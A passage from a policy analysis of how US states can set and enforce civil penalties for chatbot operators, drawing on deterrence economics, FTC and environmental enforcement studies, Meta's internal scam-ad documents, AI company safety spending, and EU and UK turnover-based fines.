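Logs determine whether the state can prove a violation and how far back its case can go. Suppose an operator faces a 10% chance of a case each year. If it keeps logs for three years, each failure has about a 27% chance of being included in a case before its logs are deleted. If it deletes logs after 90 days, that chance falls to under 3%. A rule on log retention could therefore change the expected penalty about tenfold without changing the penalty clause.

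Some operators keep large archives of users' conversations. Character.AI planned to sell the private chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Those histories are evidence, but they are also intimate records that could leak or reach people who would misuse them. A legislature could ease the conflict between preserving evidence and protecting privacy by requiring operators to keep a random sample of conversations, encrypted and open only to auditors and courts. The sample would be enough to estimate how often a chatbot fails, but not to prove what it wrote to a particular child.

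### Staffing, private suits and the right to cure

Even a state with plenty of evidence needs lawyers to bring cases. If an attorney general's office can handle two chatbot cases a year and 40 operators are breaking the law, the average operator has a 5% chance of facing a case that year. Enough staff for four cases would raise the chance to 10%. For the invented operator, the extra lawyers would cut failures by 29%, as much as doubling an uncapped penalty would.

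New York has set up a specialist team to enforce its AI safety rules and pursue online fraud and privacy violations, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). Smaller offices can share the work. For example, the eight states that sued OpenAI in October draw on the same chat logs and whistleblower accounts, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*.

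A private right of action adds enforcers at no cost to the state. If the attorney general and private claimants each have an independent 10% chance of bringing a successful case, the operator's chance of facing at least one is 19%.

A right to cure lets an operator avoid the penalty by fixing the problem after the state gives notice. If every operator has that right and uses it in time, the probability of paying is zero, and no penalty, however large, gives an operator a reason to act before the notice arrives. Georgia's version weakens the incentive less because the attorney general can decline to offer it. If the office offered it in 60% of cases, a 10% chance of paying would fall to 4%. In return, users get a fix within weeks instead of after years of litigation, and the office can reserve its lawyers for operators that refuse to fix the problem. A cure period does the least damage when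 it covers missing notices and paperwork, where a late fix undoes most of the harm.

### Failures that continue until somebody catches them

Dividing the harm by the probability of paying works well for a single act, such as one illegal dumping of waste, but chatbot failures often come from a design flaw that operates every day until somebody stops it. In *Optimal Civil Penalties*, a working paper at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, Nash (1986) asked what a single penalty for such a continuing violation should be.

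Nash's firm decides once whether to violate and then continues until the agency catches it. It gains something each year and pays a penalty P at the end. Let G be the harm per year, T the time until detection and r the interest rate. The penalty that makes violating worthwhile only if the yearly gain exceeds the yearly harm is

P = G × (1 − E[e^(−rT)]) / (r × E[e^(−rT)])

where E[ ] is the average over all the possible detection times. The factor e^(−rT) is the present value of a dollar paid when the agency catches the firm, so the formula balances the discounted stream of harm against the discounted penalty.

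If the chance of detection is constant over time, at a rate of λ per year, this simplifies to the familiar rule, P = G/λ. The penalty equals the yearly harm times the average wait for detection. If a flaw does $1 million of harm a year and takes four years to catch on average, the penalty should be $4 million, whether the agency catches it in the first month or the tenth year.

The simple rule fails when detection becomes more likely over time. Many FTC investigations begin with consumer complaints, which arrive slowly and pile up, so a violation that is nearly invisible at first becomes conspicuous later. There is then no single probability to divide the harm by. Regulators could use a different probability for each year, but Nash shows that the newest violators would then face the highest penalties. If the harm is $100 a year and the chances of detection are 1/5, 1/4 and 1 in the first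 three years, the penalties would be $500, $400 and $100. Firms would have a reason to forge old files to show that they had been breaking the law for longer.

Nash instead estimated the distribution of T from cases in which the FTC had won penalties or refunds between 1974 and 1984.

| Type of case | Cases | Caught in first year | Average time to detection | Penalty as a multiple of yearly harm |
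|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of an earlier order | 44 | 27% | 3.10 years | 3.10 |
| Continued after official notice | 18 | 61% | 1.46 years | 1.46 |
| Truth in lending | 25 | 32% | 1.86 years | 1.86 |
| Unfair or deceptive practices | 67 | 13% | 3.75 years | 3.92 |

The first three groups fit a constant chance of detection, but the last group, often driven by complaints, does not. Only nine of its 67 violations ended in the first year, compared with 16 in the third. Its multiplier of 3.92 assumes 5% interest and rises to 4.09 at 10%, so an error in the interest rate has little effect on it.

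Chatbot failures probably resemble the last group, since they too are discovered through complaints. But the figures cover only violators that the FTC caught, so they leave out violations that were never discovered. Nash also assumes that every firm the agency catches pays. For both reasons, the multipliers are too low for chatbots.

Nash's penalty is one fixed sum, but most chatbot laws set a penalty for each violation, so the total grows for as long as the flaw lasts. This reduces the multiplier needed. Suppose the flaw is certain to be detected eventually, detection takes 3.10 years on average, and the firm then pays a penalty for every failure since the start. At 5% interest, the penalty per failure needs to exceed the harm by only about 16%. This holds only if the logs are complete and the total penalty is not capped.

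### Delay between breach and payment

Nash's formula leaves out the litigation that follows detection. New Mexico's case against Meta took more than two years to reach a verdict, which Meta said it would appeal. A much larger group of states also began suing Meta in 2023, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August 2026 they announced a proposed settlement, which a court must still approve. The California Attorney General's Office values it at $17 billion (*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026), and Levy values it at $18 billion.

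Delaying the penalty by three more years would raise Nash's multiplier from 3.92 to about 4.6 at 5% interest, and from 4.09 to 5.5 at 10%. Delay matters more for a company whose investors require a higher return. An established firm that requires a 10% annual return values a $1,000 penalty due in three years at $751 today, while a start-up whose investors expect 30% values it at $455. The start-up may give the penalty even less weight if it doubts that it will still exist by then.

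Nash shows that the risk of closure is not by itself a reason for a higher penalty, because a firm that closes loses its future gains along with its future penalties. The proof does not account for owners who take their money out early, or for managers who collect a bonus this year for growth that leads to a lawsuit four years later. Legislators could offset ordinary delays in penalties by charging interest on them from the date of the breach.

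### Whether firms respond to fines or to inspections

In theory, doubling the penalty and doubling the chance of paying it have the same effect on a risk-neutral firm. Studies of pollution and workplace safety suggest that firms respond strongly to signs that a regulator is active, but less reliably to the size of the penalty.

Shimshack and Ward (2005, *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*) compared water pollution violations at American pulp and paper mills before and after regulators fined a mill in the same state. One additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year, and nearly all of the effect came from mills learning that the regulator was willing to fine. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. Mills regularly report their own discharges to the regulator, so their violations were already easy to detect.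 The fine changed their estimate of how likely the regulator was to pursue and penalise a violation once it was detected. A first penalty against a chatbot operator might have a similar effect on its competitors, but it could not make private conversations easier to observe.

Raising the penalty seems to achieve less. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency increased its hazardous-waste penalties almost tenfold. *The Effect of Punishment on Firm Compliance with Hazardous Waste Regulations* (Stafford, 2002) found that violations fell afterwards, but modestly for so large an increase. Since regulators record violations only at sites they inspect, Stafford modelled inspections and violations together. The invented chatbot operator would cut failures by 68% in response to a tenfold increase, so its formula may overstate the effect of higher penalties. However, the effect of a single national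 change is hard to separate from the effects of other events in the same years.

The best evidence on inspections comes from California, where the workplace safety agency chose some employers in dangerous industries to inspect at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) matched 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not. Compared with the others, the inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The study found no sign of lost jobs or sales. Inspectors also tell employers what is wrong, so part of the improvement may come from advice rather than fear of a penalty.

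Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found a similar effect in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, which covers a federal programme that also assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. With better predictions of where injuries would occur, the agency could have prevented about twice as many with the same number of inspections.

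More inspections do little to improve compliance if the breaches they find go unpunished. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and the same colleagues doubled the inspection rate for randomly chosen plants in Gujarat, and compliance rose only slightly. The regulator was already choosing to visit the worst polluters, so the extra random visits mostly found smaller breaches that it was unlikely to punish.

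Publicity can spread the effect of one inspection to many firms. From 2009, the federal workplace safety agency issued press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a threshold, usually $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared workplaces near employers just above the threshold with workplaces near employers just below it, which should otherwise have been alike. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. The agency would have needed 210 additional inspections for the same improvement. Employers seem to have feared the reaction of their workers, who can turn to a union or another job. Teenagers attached to a chatbot may be less ready to leave, but their parents and app stores could also react to bad publicity.

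Regulators can also concentrate their effort on repeat offenders. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) models how American industrial plants decide whether to invest in cleaner equipment when repeated air-pollution violations bring closer attention and higher fines. It estimates that pollution damage would be 164% higher if regulators spread the same total fines across all violators without escalation. The estimate comes from a simulation, so it depends on the model as well as the data. Idaho's flat $1,000 penalty does not escalate, and a lifetime cap on an operator's penalties would rule out escalation.

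The cost of capital is another argument for frequent inspections and moderate fines. Davidson, Martin and Wilson (2012) argue in *Pigou, Becker and the Regulation of Punishment‐Proof Firms* that when fines are high enough to bankrupt a violator, investors who cannot tell which firms are breaking the law charge every firm more for capital, including the honest ones. Moderate fines with frequent inspection avoid this and work better when inspection is cheap, but rare inspection with very high fines can be better when inspection is expensive. Checking for a disclosure notice is cheap, but finding one harmful exchange in millions of private chats is expensive, so the duty to disclose and the duty to prevent harmful exchanges may call for different penalties.

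### Enforcement against AI operators by December 2026

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing and exposing minors to harm. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve them. No court has ruled on the claims.

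Three of the eight states, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, have chatbot laws with a $500,000 cap, but those laws do not apply until July 2027. The attorneys general relied on older statutes instead. KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Nebraska's suit invokes its consumer protection, deceptive trade practices and age-appropriate design acts. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that the states want penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. That is 50 times the amount in Idaho's and Iowa's chatbot laws. The states also want injunctions that could halt some testing of advanced models. The older consumer laws may therefore be a bigger threat to a large operator than the new capped ones.

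Those laws reward somewhat different behaviour, though. A deception case depends largely on what the company told the public, so an operator can reduce its risk by promising less as well as by making its chatbot safer. Arizona also alleges unfairness, which covers the chatbot's design, including weak age checks and inadequate testing.

The suits also show that large companies attract attention. ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, according to the states. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, and California sued it in November over the Hugging Face attack, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). States have also acted against smaller companies. Kentucky reportedly brought the first state suit against a companion chatbot company, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI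 Safety*. Pennsylvania has acted against Character.AI over chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026).

The FTC has reached only the investigation stage. In mid-October, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Zweifel-Keegan, each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. A company that receives a subpoena pays legal fees and spends management time on it even if no penalty follows.

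The Character.AI case shows how long enforcement can take. A family sued in 2024, and the states then investigated and found potential violations. By October 2026 the company was bankrupt, and 40 attorneys general were asking the bankruptcy court to protect its users. The following month, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of the chat histories, which the company had scheduled for auction on 1 December.

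*AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms and a €5 million fine that Italy imposed over the companion app Replika under European privacy law, partly because of poor age checks. These cases arose under other laws, and no operator is publicly known to have paid a penalty under a chatbot law. By early December 2026, New York's companion law had been in force for 13 months and California's SB 243, which relies on private claimants, for 11. Most other chatbot laws take effect in 2027.

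## How companies weigh penalties against profit

An operator that neglects behavioural safety saves the cost of precautions and keeps revenue that those precautions would have driven away. A penalty smaller than this gain is in effect a price for neglect, because the operator can pay it and still be better off.

### Estimating the gain

Suppose the hypothetical operator earns $15 million a year before safety costs, a tenth of it from minors. It is considering a package of age checks, stricter classifiers, human review and testing before each update. All the figures in the table are guesses.

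| What the operator gains by refusing | Assumption | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Longer conversations | Interruptions would cost 2% of earnings | $300,000 |
| Minors' accounts | Half the earnings from minors would disappear | $750,000 |
| Faster releases | Testing would delay four updates by two weeks each, at $50,000 a week | $400,000 |
| Lower review costs | Five moderators and testers at $110,000 each | $550,000 |
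| Total | | $2,000,000 |

A real operator could estimate most of these fairly well. It can test a safeguard on a random group of users and compare their chat time and spending with everyone else's. Payroll records show what reviewers cost, and sales from earlier updates show what a delay costs. The operator should then subtract what neglect would cost it even without a penalty, such as revenue lost when subscribers leave after a scandal. An attorney general would need the same internal records to repeat the estimate.

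To remove the financial incentive not to comply, the total penalty multiplied by the probability of paying it must at least equal the gain from non-compliance. If an operator gains $2 million a year by not complying and has a 10% chance of paying, the penalty must be at least $20 million for each year of non-compliance. Under a $500,000 cap, the operator would keep $1.5 million of the $2 million even if the state caught it every year.

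New York's 2026 law lets the attorney general demand the profits an operator made from a violation. That remedy alone cannot deter an operator that expects to go unpunished for nine violations out of ten, because it would lose the profit from one and keep the profit from the other nine. Deterring that operator depends on the separate penalty of up to $25,000 per violation.

A penalty based on gain is meant to stop the violation altogether, whereas one based on harm lets a company profit from breaking the law if its gain exceeds the harm. If refusing the package did only $1 million of harm and the operator had a 10% chance of paying, a harm-based penalty would be $10 million, and the operator would still refuse. That result is hard to defend if the profits come from keeping a 14-year-old in a sexual conversation. Basing penalties on gain is also more practical, because payroll and sales are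 easier to measure than a teenager's distress.

### The day-care experiment

The best-known evidence that a fine can become a price comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied parents who collected their children after closing time, which forced a teacher to stay late. They counted late pickups for four weeks. Six randomly chosen centres then began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, and dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The other four centres changed nothing.

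| Average late pickups per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini argue that parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often. The contract did not mention lateness, and for all parents knew, a day-care centre might expel the child. In their view, the fine led parents to believe that paying 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and parents still believed this after the fine ended.

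The experiment shows that one small fine backfired, not that fines generally do. The fine was less than a baby-sitter's hourly wage, and every late parent was certain to be caught. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a very large fine would have stopped the lateness. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) described the same situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. They found the opposite effect. The fine reduced the lateness respondents expected of themselves, and their answers returned to the starting level when it ended. People may not do what they tell a survey, though, so this finding doesn't negate the experiment's result.

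Parents may avoid collecting a child late because they feel guilty towards a tired teacher, and a fine can remove that guilt by seeming to make up for the lateness. A profit-maximising company feels no guilt, so a fine cannot backfire on it in this way. When a regulator fined one American paper mill, neighbouring mills cut their pollution, as ordinary deterrence theory predicts.

The explanation based on information does apply to companies. Before a state passes a chatbot law, an operator's lawyers have to guess what a hostile attorney general might demand. A $500,000 cap could reassure them, as the 10-shekel fine reassured the parents. The operator could still face actual damages, injunctions and claims under older consumer laws, but a board that reads only the penalty clause might overlook them.

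### Polluters that profited after paying

Penalties in American air-pollution cases often fail to remove the gain from breaking the law. The Environmental Protection Agency's policy is that a penalty should at least take away any significant economic benefit of the violation. In *Profiting from Pollution*, Atkinson applied the agency's own formula to 845 civil cases against power plants, refineries and other fixed sources of pollution. In 36% of them, the company was better off for having broken the law, even after paying the penalty.

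The formula treats a delayed precaution as an interest-free loan. It has four steps:

1. Estimate what the equipment would have cost if the company had bought it on time.
2. Work out how much money, invested at that date, would have grown enough to pay for the equipment when the company finally bought it.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first to get the initial gain.
4. Add the return the company could have earned on that gain since then.

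The mining company ASARCO had to spend an estimated $150 million to bring an Arizona copper smelter into line with the law in 2015. Atkinson calculates that the same work would have cost $142.7 million in 2011, but that ASARCO could have covered the 2015 bill by investing $118.3 million in 2011. By 2015 the delay was worth about $32.6 million to the company. It paid a $4.5 million penalty and $9 million for local environmental projects, so it came out $19.1 million ahead. The law allowed a penalty of about $139 million.

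Small violators usually paid more in penalties than they had gained, while large ones usually paid less. In the 10% of cases with the highest compliance costs, the median gain was 7.9 times the penalty. Across all 845 cases, companies gained $4.15 billion and paid $961 million, so penalties would have had to be 4.3 times as high to cancel the total gain.

These figures are probably too low. Atkinson had no dates for when violations began, so he counted from when the agency referred a case to the Justice Department. ASARCO's violation in fact began in 2005, and the company did not fully comply until 2019. The total gain would still exceed the penalties unless compliance costs were overstated about fivefold. However, the calculation leaves out the companies' legal fees.

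Atkinson suspects that officials with few resources accepted small penalties to get the pollution down sooner. The average settlement with a company that had profited cut emissions that were causing between $67 million and $346 million of damage a year, so a quick deal was appealing. An attorney general who can get a chatbot fixed this month by accepting a small penalty will be tempted to do the same, and every other operator will see how small the penalty was.

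Chatbot operators can gain more from delay than polluters do. Delaying a one-off $1 million age-check system for two years saves an operator about $102,500 at 5% interest. Skipping $1 million a year of moderation over the same period saves the full $2 million, because the operator does not have to pay those wages later.

### Executive pay

A penalty on a company changes its behaviour only if it affects the people who make the decisions. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) models a company whose shareholders set a manager's pay after they learn what the fine will be. The manager receives a share of profits and divides the company's effort between a beneficial activity and a harmful but profitable one.

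In one numerical example, a manager puts 36% of the company's effort into a harmful activity when there is no fine. The activity earns the company 1.8 and does 9 of harm to others, in arbitrary units. The government then introduces a fine that takes about 13% of the profit from the activity. If the manager's contract stays the same, harm falls to 7.65. But the fine also makes the manager's share of profits less valuable, so the manager works less. Shareholders respond by raising that share from 0.40% to 0.42%, and harm rises to 8.17. The new contract undoes almost two-fifths of the fine's effect, even though nobody asked the manager to break the law.

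A flat fine for crossing a legal limit can be even weaker. With a fine of 0.25 in the same example, the company obeys any limit that lets it put at least 10% of its effort into the harmful activity. Under a stricter limit, obeying would cost more than the fine, so the company goes back to 36% and pays. A cap on total penalties turns per-violation penalties into a flat fine for any operator certain to reach the cap. A state that adds duties without raising the cap could therefore lead an operator to stop meeting duties it used to meet.

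A company can undo a personal fine on its manager by promising to pay it. A fine of 0.04 is twice what the manager earns, and shareholders would have to give up another 0.44 of profit in performance pay to restore the old incentive. Promising to cover the fine would be far cheaper, and Admati and colleagues point out that executives' contracts routinely include insurance and indemnities of this kind. They see criminal liability for leaders as perhaps the strongest deterrent, since a company cannot serve a prison sentence for its chief executive, but they concede that prosecutors seldom win such cases.

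### Discounts for cooperation

Governments often reduce penalties for companies that monitor themselves or report their own violations. Admati and colleagues find that these reductions can increase harm, because a company that expects a lower penalty has less reason to avoid harmful conduct before it is caught.

In their example, the authorities have a 40% chance of detecting misconduct in each period. A company can adopt a compliance programme that raises this chance to 60% in return for a 40% reduction in the fine. The table shows the expected harm for three sizes of fine.

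| Share of the misconduct profit that the full fine takes | No programme | Voluntary programme with the discount | Compulsory programme, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 7.1 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| One-third | 13.1 | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| One-sixth | 15.6 | Company declines | 11.2 |

With the largest fine, the programme shortens the misconduct by a third, but the company commits nearly three times as much while it lasts. With the middle fine, the discount is worth less, and the effect of earlier detection outweighs it. Discounts for self-reporting follow the same pattern. When the full fine takes two-thirds of the profit, a 50% discount leads the company to break the law for two periods and then confess at the start of the third if it hasn't been caught, which raises harm from 7.9 to 9.2.

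Governments offer discounts on penalties to companies that report their own misconduct because they struggle to discover it themselves. The American Justice Department argues that guaranteeing leniency to companies that come forward also prevents misconduct. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that self-reporting can save enforcement costs, a benefit that Admati and colleagues leave out of their model. The saving could be large for chatbots, since the operator already holds the logs that a regulator would spend months trying to get.

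*Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct* (Scholz, 1997) gives another reason for leniency. Workplaces became safer after inspectors imposed a penalty, but the size of the penalty made little difference. Scholz attributes this to busy managers, who overlook risks they would want to fix until an inspection draws their attention to them. He also reports that regulators who ignored minor breaches by cooperative firms and punished other firms severely reduced injuries more than regulators who applied the rules strictly to every firm. Regulators who take this approach still need to be able to impose a large penalty, because otherwise a firm loses nothing by refusing to cooperate.

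The disagreement depends largely on whether the company profits from the violation. The model of Admati and colleagues covers misconduct that remains profitable even after the fine. A classifier that misses slang for suicide earns an operator little or nothing, so a discount for reporting the flaw gives it no reason to create more flaws. A romantic persona that keeps teenagers subscribed brings in revenue, so a discount could encourage the operator to keep it. A legislature could make monitoring compulsory, as in the last column of the table, and allow discounts for prompt reporting only on the part of a penalty that exceeds what the operator gained.

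### Meta's scam advertising

In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta compared its revenue from scam advertising with the fines it expected (articles reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). In one document, Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. In another, it estimated that the scam ads with the most legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, and concluded that this almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads."

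According to the same document, Meta's leaders decided to act only in response to impending regulation, rather than voluntarily vet advertisers more strictly. Executives then proposed to concentrate on countries where they feared regulatory action soon. If that account is right, the company directed its safety effort according to the probability of enforcement, much as deterrence theory predicts.

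According to the documents, the Meta team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 also could not take measures that would cost the company more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. Revenue lost from honest ads that the team blocked by mistake counted toward this limit. Meta banned advertisers only when its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and it charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold more for their ads.

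Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams." He denied that the company acted only when forced, and said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He said the widely reported estimate that a tenth of Meta's 2024 revenue came from scams and banned goods was rough and too inclusive. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million such ads in 2025. The documents include plans to cut the share of revenue from prohibited ads from 10.1% in 2024 to 5.8% in 2027.

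Taken at face value, the figures show that a year's revenue from the riskiest ads was seven times the largest penalty Meta expected. Meta's gain from these ads was somewhat smaller than the revenue, because without them it would have sold some of the same space to honest advertisers. Still, the documents are unusually direct evidence that staff at a large technology company compared fines with revenue in writing. They concern advertising, and no comparable document from a chatbot operator has become public.

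A second report, in December 2025, described a dedicated Meta team that cut banned content's share of the company's Chinese advertising revenue from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary.

### What AI companies spend on safety

Public figures on AI companies' safety budgets are scarce and hard to interpret. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, announced that it had filed an S-1, the document an American company must file before first selling shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026), the company warned investors of possible harm to people and costly consequences for itself, and reported $16.286 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026. That averages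 about $500,000 every eight minutes.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so it can clearly afford a larger safety budget. He thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, which may be because it was written for investors. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that analysts might call the company slow and too safe if a rival released a stronger chatbot first. A prospectus is therefore a poor guide to what a company does about safety in private.

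Research budgets don't show how much companies spend on safety. Straight Arrow News reports that Anthropic has spent almost all of its revenue on research and development and expects the share to fall to 65%, while Google spends up to 15%. These totals combine safety with the much larger cost of making models more capable. Some work also serves both purposes, since training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell.

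Outsiders can't easily check whether a company keeps its promises. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team studying how to control superhuman AI. It dissolved the team the following May, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. The pledge wasn't about how chatbots treat users, but a pledge about moderators would be just as hard to verify.

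Independent indices grade AI companies on what they do and disclose. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, graded seven companies, and Anthropic received the highest mark, a C+. The grades cover catastrophic risks and governance as well as present harms, so readers cannot tell from a good mark how a company's chatbot treats a distressed teenager or how much the company spent on behavioural safety.

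### Product changes after lawsuits and publicity

Operators' products offer better evidence than their budgets. OpenAI and Character.AI both changed how their chatbots treat minors soon after families sued them.

| Date | Outside pressure | Operator's change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A mother sues Character.AI over her son's suicide | Character.AI announces hotline pop-ups and reminders after an hour of use |
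| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for under-18s |
| 26 August 2025 | The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sue OpenAI over his suicide | |
| 2 September 2025 | | OpenAI announces parental controls |
| 11 September 2025 | The FTC orders seven companies, including both operators, to answer questions about companion chatbots | |
| 29 September 2025 | | OpenAI releases the parental controls |
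| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243 | |
| 29 October 2025 | | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November |

All of these announcements came before the first of the new chatbot penalties took effect in November 2025, so fines under those laws cannot explain them. Character.AI's last change was expensive because the company stopped offering its main product to a whole group of users.

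The sequence doesn't establish which pressure mattered. The companies may have acted early because they expected penalties or feared damages, which in a single death case can far exceed a $1,000 statutory award. OpenAI released its controls 34 days after the Raine suit was filed, so its engineers may already have been working on them by then. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators when it announced its ban. Parents, app stores and business customers could have demanded the same changes, and some employees surely wanted to keep their product from hurting children.

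Reputation is the hardest of these to separate from the law, because a lawsuit produces both a legal claim and a news story. How strongly it deters a company depends on who is harmed. Atkinson cites research by Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues that found no meaningful reputational penalty for environmental violations, perhaps because the people harmed by pollution are seldom the company's customers. The Meta documents suggest a similar pattern. In 2022 the company told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, since those scams could upset advertisers and public figures, while it classed scam ads in general as a "low severity" problem. Reputation should protect a chatbot's victims better because they are its users, but it offers little protection when the harm stays private, as it can for a teenager whose conversations nobody else reads.

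To isolate the effect of a penalty, researchers would need to compare similar users under different penalties at the same time. OpenAI and Character.AI changed their products for minors across the whole country, so no state was left unchanged for comparison. The state laws that take effect in July 2027 could make such a comparison possible. Researchers could open matched test accounts in Idaho, which has a $500,000 cap, in Georgia, which has none, and in a state with no chatbot law, and measure how often the same chatbot fails in each before and after that date. Idaho and Georgia also differ in their duties and in how they count violations, so the cap alone would not explain a gap between them. If the chatbot behaves the same everywhere, researchers could not tell whether the operator ignores state penalties or applies the strictest state's rules to everyone.

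## Penalties scaled to revenue

The amount or maximum of a revenue-scaled penalty is a percentage of a company's turnover (its total sales before costs), so the penalty grows with the company. None of the American chatbot laws described so far works this way, but European and British regulators already have such penalties for AI, online services and personal data.

### Whose turnover, and how much of it

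Legislators first have to decide which territory's sales to count. An operator with $1 billion in American turnover makes about $6 million of it in Idaho, if its customers are spread evenly. A fine of 3% of Idaho turnover would be $180,000, well below the state's current $500,000 cap. A small state therefore has to count sales made elsewhere to deter a large company. But if all fifty states charged 3% of national turnover for the same conduct, the operator would owe 150% of a year's sales. This problem is smaller in the European Union, because its 27 countries share one set of maximums and must consider fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct.

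Lawmakers also have to specify which companies' sales count. If a group with €20 billion in turnover puts its chatbot in a subsidiary with €20 million, a fine capped at 3% of turnover could reach €600 million if the whole group's sales count, but only €600,000 if just the subsidiary's do. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed, in a case against the Danish furniture chain ILVA, that the maximum fine under European privacy law depends on the turnover of the whole "undertaking", which can include a parent company and its other subsidiaries.

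Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, bases maximum penalties on worldwide revenue, but only from the relevant parts of regulated services, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties*. If Ofcom holds other companies in the group jointly liable, it uses the group's revenue instead.

A percentage of turnover can be the fine itself or only its maximum. A fine of exactly 3% would be easy to predict, but a firm would pay the same for a missing disclosure notice as for a chatbot that encourages suicide. The European and British laws set maximums and let the regulator decide the amount.

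These laws also pair the percentage with a fixed sum. When the maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, the fixed sum applies to companies with less than €500 million in turnover and the percentage to larger ones. When the maximum is whichever is lower, the percentage applies to the smaller companies and the fixed sum to the larger ones. Read literally, that gives a start-up with no revenue a maximum fine of zero.

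### The European and British maximums

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). In the table, the AI Act's maximum penalties come from the amended text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, and the British maximums come from the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's privacy law. The higher of the two figures normally applies.

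| Law and type of breach | Maximum fine | Fines apply from | Relevance to chatbot behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned practices | €35m or 7% of worldwide turnover | 2 August 2025 | Manipulation or exploitation that causes significant harm |
| AI Act, transparency and other listed duties | €15m or 3% | 2 August 2026 for transparency | Failing to tell users they are talking to AI |
| AI Act, misleading information to authorities | €7.5m or 1% | 2 August 2025 | Indirect |
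| AI Act, general-purpose models | €15m or 3% | 2 August 2026 | Indirect, through the underlying model |
| GDPR, less serious breaches | €10m or 2% | 25 May 2018 | Failing to build in data protection |
| GDPR, more serious breaches | €20m or 4% | 25 May 2018 | Using personal data without a legal basis |
| UK Online Safety Act | £18m or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue | 2025 for the main duties | Only some kinds of chatbot |

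Under the AI Act, the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized enterprises, broadly those with fewer than 250 staff, for every fine under Article 99 (the first three rows of the table). The 2026 amendments extended this to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies, except for banned practices. Article 101, which covers providers of general-purpose models, makes no such allowance for small providers.

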